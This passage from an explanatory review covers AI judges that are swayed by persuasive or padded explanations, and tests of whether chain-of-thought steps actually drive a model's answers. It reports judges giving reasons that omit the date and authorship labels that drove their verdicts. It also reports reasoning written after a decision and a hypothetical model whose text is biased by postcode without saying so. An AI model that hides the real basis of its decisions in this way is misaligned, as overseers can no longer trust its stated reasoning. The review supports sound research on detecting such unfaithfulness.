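| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched text | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain justification, and 13.8 points less often when they came with a chain of thought. Deliberate persuasion had no greater effect, at 12.5 points. Three models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how much rhetoric each persuasion technique added. Their ratings did not correlate with how much the technique misled the judges.

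Explanations changed even confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect without an explanation, it accepted between 36% and 39% when one was added. A slightly different prompt can be expected to change some verdicts, but the judge accepted only 10% when the added text was vacuous.

The researchers supplied supporting explanations for right and wrong answers alike, so the existence of an explanation was no evidence that an answer was right. Trusting a coherent one may have seemed reasonable to the judges because they often couldn't answer the questions themselves, but ignorance wasn't the only cause, since persuasive arguments also misled them on easier questions. On a set of 70 that they answered with 93% accuracy by themselves, the judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when given no explanation and 77% when given a persuasive argument.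 This drop was about half as large as on the main set, so knowing the answer seems to offer some protection.

### A lower bar

A judge that accepts more of everything has a different fault from one that can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two with a pair of formulas:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

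c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. The quantity d′ measures how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The quantity c measures how strict the judge is, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily.

Adding a plain justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84 and d′ from 0.54 to 0.61, based on the average rates in the table. When Cai and colleagues did the calculation separately for each judge, c fell by an average of 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, and d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which could be due to chance. The judges accepted answers more readily without clearly becoming better or worse at telling right from wrong. The estimates of d′ are imprecise, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

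The judges accepted many more wrong answers but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56% and 57%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the increase in accepted wrong answers.

The controls help to show what made the judges more lenient. Vacuous text made them slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation wasn't enough. Mismatched text made all 14 much stricter, even though it was fluent and used the right vocabulary. The text apparently had to support the particular answer. Cai and colleagues say only that the controls "suggest a role" for such support. Their caution is sensible, because a mismatched explanation also gives the judge a reason to think the writer was confused. The vacuous text ended by claiming only "moderate confidence", which may have made some judges stricter.

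### Specific details that nobody checks

These results complicate the case for rewarding specificity. The judges gave no credit for generic text, but they did for text about the image in front of them, whether or not it supported a right answer. In another test, 12 judges decided whether an answer named the correct object in a photograph. They rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, 57.5% of those with a plain justification, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object the answer named. For a wrong answer, the box marked the wrong object, so it should have made the mistake easier to see.

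More detail didn't necessarily increase acceptance. One of the 41 persuasion techniques, which filled the argument with information, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by about 14 points, barely more than a plain justification did. Most of the effect came from having any support specific to the case.

Popper valued specific claims because they are easier to refute, but this helps only if somebody tries to refute them. The judges did use the images, since discrimination got worse in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type when the researchers replaced the images with blank ones. But the text also made the judges more lenient. A rubric that gives marks for precise details could make this worse by rewarding a false detail twice, once for being specific and once for making the answer seem right. The bank's invented explanation, with its 45% and 43%, would benefit from such a rubric.

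### Judges that resisted, and attempts to fix the rest

Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without explanations and 63% to 68% with them. It became slightly stricter whenever there was any text, even vacuous text, so whether the text supported the answer seems to have made no difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 28% to between 34% and 39%, and it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Luna still accepted most of the wrong answers, and in the test with photographs, explanations made it less likely to reject them.

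The other four closed models lost between 4 and 13 points, and the eight open models, which have at most 32 billion parameters, lost about 20 on average. More capable judges may be harder to mislead. The researchers set the closed models to do as little reasoning as their developers allow, so the results may understate what these models can do. But when six of the open judges reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers, though by slightly less than without the reasoning.

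Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the instructions for ten judges, which didn't include the two exceptions. Persuasive explanations had cut the share of wrong answers these judges rejected from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised it to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive, or asking them to summarise it, made almost no difference.

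The instruction to be conservative again mostly made judges reject more answers, both right and wrong. Gemma 3-12B, an open model, rejected 49% of wrong answers, up from 26%, but also 25% of right answers, up from 10%. Another model became slightly worse at catching wrong answers. A developer would have to test the instruction on each judge before relying on it.

Models often give an answer and its explanation as one block of text. When the researchers merged the two, explanations raised the six open judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the two were separate. Showing the judge the answer first, without the explanation, would avoid the problem when only the answer needs grading, but it doesn't help when the grader wants to assess the explanation.

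### Finding the steps that mattered

A judge grading a chain of thought for necessity has to identify which steps affected the answer. Du and colleagues measured a step's effect by its "advantage", which is how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching its original answer.

Du and colleagues estimated each chance by making the model finish the problem 50 times from the same point. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from 50 attempts will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, so in a response with a hundred steps, several steps would seem to matter just by luck. They therefore looked for jumps that persisted over the following steps, and counted a step as consequential only if the probability that it had changed the chance by more than 10 points was at least 95%.

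The labels are based on noisy estimates, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them. To estimate the best score a judge could get, called the noise ceiling, the researchers computed labels from half of the continuations and used the other half to predict them. The best untrained judge reached only a ninth of that ceiling.

Du and colleagues also trained critics, which are language models fine-tuned on steps with known advantages. If a grader inspected only the 0.5% of steps that the critic ranked highest, 55% to 60% of those steps would be consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. On a maths competition that the critics hadn't trained on, the results were about the same for wrong answers and 18% to 29% for right ones. About 2% of steps picked at random would be consequential. Using a bigger model as the critic hardly helped, which suggests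 that the text may not contain much more information about which steps matter.

The good results on wrong answers may overstate the critic's ability. In those responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to flag such steps without understanding the reasoning. Right answers are also more interesting to a grader who wants to know how a model solved a problem.

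In many correct responses, the particular steps on the page make little difference to the answer. Du and colleagues counted the responses in which the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward. A fresh attempt from any point in such a response would usually have reached the same answer. Turning on the smallest model's "thinking" mode raised the share of these responses from 24% to 61%.

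A hint in the question can have the same effect. The researchers gave the model 100 everyday moral conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. A judge that graded the other responses on how well they argued would mostly be grading text that had not changed the outcome.

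These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters for the reasoning and 32 billion for the judging. But the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also did little better than guessing when Nikankin and colleagues had it sort important steps from removable ones. Their experiments deleted steps instead of resampling after them, so two different measures of importance gave similar results.

### The reasons judges give

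AI judges often write a reason for their verdict, and a developer might hope that a misled judge's reason would mention what misled it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this by attaching labels to the texts being judged. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In one run, they labeled the first text in each pair as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, and in another they swapped the labels.

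GPT-4o chose the first answer to the everyday questions 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% when it was labeled old, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have depended on the labels. For Gemini the difference was 16 points. Labels about the author also affected Gemini, which chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when the labels were reversed. None of the reasons either judge gave, in any condition, mentioned a label. Both judges praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

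A judge could reasonably prefer recent answers, since facts go out of date, but then it should have given the date as its reason. The prompt did ask for only a brief explanation, which leaves little room for secondary factors. With 100 pairs per test, the smallest differences that Marioriyad and colleagues report, of three or four points, could be chance, but the 30-point difference is far too large for that. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they inserted reasons into chains of thought and the models' later explanations left them out.

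In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied AI judges that compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so a tie was the correct verdict. The researchers gave five small open judges false labels for the kind of system that had written each summary, and then gave them the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries hadn't changed.

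Giving the AI judges a rubric did not stop them from favouring padded summaries. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary prompt, and by 9 to 14 points under a rubric covering accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Between 48% and 70% of the judges' explanations under the rubric used language that matched the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. Similar rubrics are commonly used to grade explanations, so those grades may have the same problem.

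A stricter procedure worked better: the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, scored the summaries from those notes alone, and then gave a verdict. Padding now shifted at most 2% of verdicts, and revealing the true labels changed 5% to 22%. The judges also declared far more ties, which explains part of their stability, but a tie was usually correct. Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error, though, and under the ordinary prompt, false labels shown from the start hardly moved verdicts in the direction they suggested. Still, a judge that has to commit to quotations before choosing has less freedom to invent reasons afterwards.

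### Why developers use AI judges anyway

The strongest argument for AI judges is scale. JUPE has about 21,000 items, and the 14 judges gave about 300,000 verdicts on them. Cai and colleagues had four annotators rate 60 items to check the quality of their questions and explanations. Paying people to give all 300,000 verdicts would be prohibitively expensive, and a company that evaluates a new model every few weeks faces the same problem. Marioriyad and colleagues, who are critical of AI judges, acknowledge that these judges can take on new tasks without a purpose-built metric and often correlate well with human preferences.

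When the aim is to find faithful explanations, though, an AI judge that agrees with people can repeat their mistakes. A judge that perfectly matched the novices in the 2008 experiment would have rated a circular explanation higher for mentioning brain scans.

AI judges are easier to test than people, who can't forget an explanation before judging the same answer again. A developer can show an AI judge an answer with its explanation, without it, and with an explanation of something else, and count how often the verdict changes. Cai and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for right and wrong answers, along with the judge's bar for accepting an answer and its discrimination score, so that a judge that has only become more lenient doesn't look more accurate.

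## Removing parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer needs them

AI judges did poorly at identifying which steps had affected an answer. Anyone who can run the model can test this more directly by removing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers call this an ablation test. They have tried it on the words of a question, the steps of a chain of thought, and the knowledge stored in the model.

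### Deleting the highlighted words

Before language models could write fluent explanations, many systems explained a decision by highlighting the words behind it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets, including film reviews and reports of medical trials, in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. A system whose highlights match those marks looks plausible, but it may have relied on other words. To test for that, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures:

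comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the highlighted part, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. If the highlights are faithful, deleting them should greatly reduce m, so comprehensiveness should be high. Showing the model only the highlights should reduce m only slightly, so a good "sufficiency" score is, confusingly, low.

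Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 that the review "The plot is a mess and the acting is dreadful" is negative, and highlights "dreadful". With only that word, the probability is 0.93, for a sufficiency of 0.02. Without it, the probability is still 0.85, because "mess" also indicates a negative review, so comprehensiveness is only 0.10. Either word is enough for the model to classify the review as negative, so neither is necessary. If the system had highlighted both words, deleting them might have lowered the probability to 0.50, for a comprehensiveness of 0.45.

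People's highlights can also be incomplete, because a passage can be enough to support an answer without being all the evidence for it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark every supporting passage in some of the data. They offered their measures as a simple starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. One difficulty is that a review with words missing isn't normal English, so a model's confidence may drop because the text is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

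### Four ways to tamper with a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the method to written reasoning. Most of their experiments used a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, which wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question. The questions came from eight sets. Each of their four tests was meant to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

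One test is to cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and make it answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after the full reasoning, the later sentences didn't change the answer, and the model may have settled on it before writing them. Researchers call reasoning post-hoc when the model writes it after settling on an answer.

They also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. Another model then changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the reasoning. If it had still chosen 7.2%, it would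 have either ignored the altered text or corrected the mistake without stating the correction.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the exact wording mattered by having a model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question. A fall in accuracy would have suggested that the original phrasing carried information a human reader couldn't see. Finally, they replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, because a longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. If the dots had raised accuracy, the model could have been doing useful computation that its written reasoning didn't show.

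The dots did not raise accuracy, and the paraphrases barely changed it, so for this model and these questions, the reasoning probably helped because of its content. Results from the other two tests varied widely by type of question. The table's middle columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Changed by cutting short | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
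|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 7% | 15% | 82% → 84% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

The model needed its reasoning for algebra but hardly used it for school science, which it could answer anyway. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only a point, but a quarter of the answers changed when the researchers cut it short. A model can follow its reasoning closely and be led to a wrong answer as often as to a right one, so testing whether it depends on the reasoning doesn't measure how good the reasoning is.

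Larger models depended less on what they wrote. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. On sums, reasoning had less effect as the model grew or the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest using a smaller model when faithful reasoning is important. That advice is doubtful, because a model that didn't need to write its reasoning down may still have reached its answer that way. A teacher who writes out a long division on the board may already know the answer, but the working may still be how she found it. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that nobody could say how much weight each test deserves without an independent view of the model's real reasoning.

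### Replacing one step and starting again

Since 2025, several groups have scored individual reasoning steps instead of whole chains. They differ in what they replace a step with and in whether they let the model rewrite the steps after it. Both choices affect how many steps they find necessary.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. They count a chain as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To test a step in such a chain, a model writes something different in its place and carries on to a new answer, several times over. The new text must not repeat the content of the old. Without that rule, the model could simply write the same step again, which is a weakness of measures based on resampling. Another model then scores each new chain for sound logic as well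 as for its answer, and

PNS(step) ≈ 1 − average score of the replacement chains

If the replacements average 0.3, the step scores 0.7. The procedure drops steps that score below a chosen threshold.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this cut chains by Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0. The average fell from 9.2 to 5.1 on the harder MATH-500, and only from 12.5 to 12.3 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The procedure prunes only chains that reach the right answer, and Qwen solved just 17% of the AIME problems, so the small reduction there doesn't show that hard problems need every step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that solved 79% of the AIME problems, went from 158 steps to 68 on them.

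Accuracy also rose after pruning, for instance from 90% to 97% for Qwen on GSM8K. This proves little, because the procedure has access to the correct answer while it edits. Yu and colleagues ran a fairer check by putting pruned chains into prompts as worked examples for new questions. DeepSeek-V3 then solved 99.9% of the GSM8K problems, up from 97.6% with unpruned examples, using a third as many words. But Qwen-2.5-72B dropped from 84.0% to 81.2% on MATH-500, so some of the deleted steps were probably useful to it.

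### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, leave the step where it is and slightly change its numbers. They then make the model answer immediately, with no chance to repair the damage. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

N = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

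S = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

"Answer" here means the answer the model gave after its full, unaltered reasoning. N measures necessity and S measures sufficiency. The score ignores their signs, so a step that pushes the model away from its final answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards that answer.

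Suppose a model solves a problem and then checks the result by another method. Altering the numbers in the check lowers the probability of the model's answer only from 0.96 to 0.95, so N is 0.01. When the original working is altered, the probability is 0.60 with the check intact and 0.10 with the check altered too, so S is 0.50 and the score is 0.255. If we tested only necessity, we would conclude that the check had almost no effect. The second comparison applies the remedy for overdetermination that Woodward and others prefer, but it's only a partial remedy here because the model may also be able to solve the problem without relying on any of the text.

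Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the best average score. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which a reader would be least likely to suspect. Some were self-checks that the model apparently did not use.

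The 0.005 cut-off is arbitrary, and many steps fall between decorative and decisive. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Deleting many steps at once gives better evidence. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy quickly collapsed when they removed the highest-scoring ones. Two steps that back each other up can both seem unnecessary when removed one at a time. If that had been the usual reason for low scores, removing half of the steps together should have reduced accuracy much more.

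The researchers also found evidence of this difference in the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations on low-scoring steps from those on high-scoring ones, and added the result to the model's activations on steps where it had ignored a planted error. On one set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model then switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases, compared with 4% when the researchers added random numbers of the same overall size. The effect was weaker in a model from the Llama family, at 18% against 4%. These figures come from the layer where each method worked best, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that "using" a step corresponds to something in the activations.

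### Step necessity in current models

These methods need a model's internal probabilities or a lot of rewriting. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, designed a cheaper test that works on closed models and costs one or two dollars per model and task. They delete one sentence of the reasoning, show the model the question and the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer when shown alone with the question. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive or negative.

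| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Maths: necessary | Maths: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, except those trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The low necessity figures are believable but less damning than they seem, because the model always sees the review, and a capable model can tell that "very, very slow" is a complaint without any written reasoning.

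The high figures are harder to believe. In the sufficiency test on reviews, o4-mini saw the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, then chose between two answers. It matched its original answer 1.6% of the time, though random guessing would have matched it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that many of its replies were empty or unreadable and the software counted them as changed answers, which would inflate necessity as well. The paper reports a similar error with Claude Opus, whose measured necessity on sorting news stories by topic fell from 73% to 3.5% after the software was corrected to read its answers properly. Misread answers usually look like changed answers, so this kind of test is more likely to overstate necessity than to understate it.

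A low score could also mean that the model had several good routes to its answer. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out by arguing that if a model has k independent routes, necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's 0.1% on reviews would then require at least 1,000 routes, which they treat as absurd. This gets the inequality backwards. An upper limit of 1/k means that 0.1% is compatible with 1,000 routes or fewer, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as in the firing squad.

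The experiment with invented reviews is more informative. When a review contained a single clue, 3% of Claude Opus's steps were necessary. When it contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, 35% were. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 8% to 28%. So the share of a model's steps that are necessary can depend on whether the question leaves anything to work out.

Asking a model to justify its steps did little to make its answer depend on them. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote more about necessity, but its necessity score on reviews rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

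### Reasoning that matters only as a whole

Some models seem unable to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Kimi-K2.5 judged 79% of film reviews correctly when it reasoned first and 3% when Basu and Chakraborty told it to answer with one word. On maths problems it scored 96% with reasoning and 2% without, yet only 1.4% of its steps were individually necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding", because the model needs the reasoning as a whole but rarely needs any single step.

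The 3% accuracy figure is unreliable, because a model that guessed whether each review was positive would be right about half the time. To be wrong 97% of the time, it would have to recognise the right answer and avoid it. Basu and Chakraborty tried three wordings of the instruction, got 0% with each, and concluded that the format was not the problem. But a score of 0% on a question with two options suggests that the format was the problem and that the replies contained no readable answer.

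The pattern is probably real, since other experiments show it without this problem. Nikankin and colleagues could delete more than half of the steps from reasoning that their models needed. Reasoning can be necessary as a whole even if no single step is, just as a table with six legs needs legs but can lose any one of them. A grader who averages necessity over single steps would score such reasoning near zero, the same as text that the model never used.

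### Settling on an answer early

Cutting the reasoning short after every sentence also shows when a model settles on its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues did this with several open models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). Qwen3-4B changed its answer while reasoning on only 32% of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

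How often the answer changed depended heavily on the task. When Qwen3-4B had to pick a software tool for a request, its answer stayed the same from start to finish 98% of the time. The figure was 59% for multiple-choice questions and 19% for maths problems with a numerical answer. Datta and colleagues also tried much harder questions, including 2026 AIME problems. The models changed their answers more often on these, but still wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning after the last change.

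In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the answer a model had settled on with what its written reasoning showed. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict the final answer partway through the reasoning. They also forced the model to answer early, and had another language model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had settled on an answer. On MMLU, exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with high accuracy almost from the start, while the model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

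They summarised this as the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, where zero means that the reader, using the text, improved as fast as the probe, using the activations. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the probe still improved much faster than the reader on hard questions. The probe also succeeded earlier in the reasoning for larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 than for smaller ones, which fits the finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models depend less on their reasoning.

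Text that comes after the last change of answer may still be useful. A self-check leaves most answers alone and corrects a few, so its value only shows up over many questions. When Datta and colleagues used a probe to stop Qwen3-4B once its answer looked stable, they saved 500 tokens per question but lost about 2% of accuracy. Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy.

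Second thoughts in the text also seem to reflect real uncertainty in the model. Boppana and colleagues found that remarks in which a model backtracks or suddenly realises something appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. Their results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same moment as the remark. A grader can therefore treat such remarks as a sign that the model was uncertain about the question, but not as evidence of when the shift happened.

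### Making the model forget what a step says

A model can still use a fact, such as that metals conduct heat, after someone deletes it from the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model instead of the text. For each step, they briefly trained the model to make the step's main words less likely in that context, while keeping its behaviour on other reasoning steady. They then had the altered model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had probably relied on the step's content.

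They tested four open models with at most 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science, sport and general knowledge. They counted a chain of reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changed the answer. This happened for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and the questions. They also planted mistakes in the written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues had done. Unlearning changed more answers than the mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. With Llama-3-8B on hard school science questions, for example, unlearning changed 40% of answers and the mistakes changed 16%.

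Imprecise edits could cause such changes by damaging the model in general. Tutek and colleagues checked for this and found that 95% to 99% of answers to other questions in the same set stayed the same, and that scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Still, if each edit flips 3% of unrelated answers, a five-step chain has about a 14% chance that at least one edit flips its answer by accident. That could account for much of the 22%, but not for the 71%.

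An unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have been able to reach the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The unlearning experiments had to be limited to questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. Deleting the entire chain of thought changes none of these answers, so the cutting test would class all of that reasoning as post-hoc. But unlearning showed that the model often relied on the knowledge in the reasoning, even though it didn't need to write it out.

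People were poor at recognising the steps that mattered by this measure. Participants' ratings of how strongly a step supported the model's answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much unlearning that step lowered the model's confidence. The correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the model more confident.

### Removing the sentence and removing the reason

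When philosophers call part of an explanation necessary, they usually mean that the thing it mentions is necessary. An ablation test on a chain of thought removes the sentence but not the thing it mentions, and either one can be necessary without the other.

A sentence can state the real reason for an answer and still fail an ablation test. Suppose a bank's model applies the 43% limit and compares the two figures internally as soon as it reads the application. Deleting its sentence about the debt doesn't change the answer, because the model still has the application and repeats the comparison. Under most of the tests, the sentence would count as decorative, even though it correctly describes the decision. This is probably common on easy questions, where models settle on an answer early.

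A sentence can also pass an ablation test and still leave out the real reason. Suppose another bank's model reasons in writing, and the applicant's postcode affects what it writes. For one applicant it writes that a debt ratio of 45% is far too high, and for an identical applicant from a better postcode it writes that 45% is only slightly over the limit. Each decision follows from the text, so replacing the sentence about debt would reverse it. That sentence would score high for necessity, even though neither chain would mention the postcode. The two loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues that differed only in religious affiliation are a real case much like this.

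Ablation scores are still useful for judging whether someone monitoring a model can rely on its text. A model that can't do a task without writing out its reasoning has less opportunity to do the important work out of sight. But a high score shows only that the answer depended on the text. To find out why the model wrote that text, one has to change something that came before it, as the bank's engineer did by changing the postcode on the application.

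## Whether ablation scores track the real reasons

One way to check the ablation tests themselves is to plant the reason for an answer and see which tests detect it.

### Planting a reason

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests these metrics by editing the facts stored in models. In its example, one copy of a model is edited to give Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to give London. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

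They showed one copy both explanations and scored each with the test under examination. They call the result the test's causal diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A test that scores at random gets 50%. The researchers made most of the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, and supplied explanations that mentioned that fact. They used two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four kinds of question: simple facts, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts.

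Four of the tests came from Lanham and colleagues and were scored by how far the probability of the original answer fell. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The rows below follow Zaman and Srivastava's ranking, which counts head-to-head wins.

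| Test | Both models, average | Both models, range | Qwen, supplied explanations | Qwen, its own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace reasoning with dots | 73% | 56–89% | 68% | 50% |
| Cut reasoning short | 65% | 44–86% | 58% | 52% |
| Plant a mistake | 54% | 40–64% | 57% | 48% |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 55% | 32–94% | 46% | 50% |
| Paraphrase | 48% | 39–56% | 49% | 58% |
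| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 56% | 35–90% | 47% | 49% |
| Simulatability | 50% | 50–51% | 50% | 50% |

Only the test with dots beat chance for both models on all four kinds of question, and it still got about one pair in four wrong. Graders have to score explanations that models write themselves, and when Qwen wrote its own, that test did no better than chance and the paraphrasing test did best. However, the overall difference between supplied and model-written explanations was not statistically significant. Qwen's own explanations also often ignored the planted fact, so some of the "faithful" labels were probably wrong.

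The edits did not always work either. If an edit works, the model should find the faithful explanation less surprising than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the analogy results, including CC-SHAP's 94%, unreliable.

The results depended heavily on how the tests were scored. When the researchers recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, which is how many published necessity figures are calculated, the four tests from Lanham and colleagues scored between 44% and 57%. In an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and found no test that beat chance throughout. The test with dots scored 28% on simple facts with Gemma in that version and 89% in the final one. Half-points for ties could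 have raised the 28% to at most 64%, so something else must have changed too. Zaman and Srivastava do note that keeping or dropping the sign of the change in probability makes a large difference to a score.

The test that scored highest may also have done so for the wrong reason. Its score for Qwen on simple facts rose from 83% to 95% when a single "..." replaced the whole explanation. Zaman and Srivastava attribute this to the text being more natural, but the replacement also makes both explanations in a pair identical. As long as both lead to the same answer, the probability after the replacement is the same, and the comparison depends only on which explanation left the model more confident. That would explain why Qwen's score was 94.8% whether the replacement was dots, stars, dashes or dollar signs. A model that has just read that Berlin is the capital is presumably less confident after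 an explanation that names London. A test can therefore do well on this benchmark by detecting a clash with the prompt. The bank's invented explanation about debt would not clash with anything, because its figures were correct.

Other researchers have asked experts to label faithful and unfaithful reasoning, or have built tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these benchmarks are also tied to particular tasks, which limits how far their results generalise.

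### Failing one test and passing another

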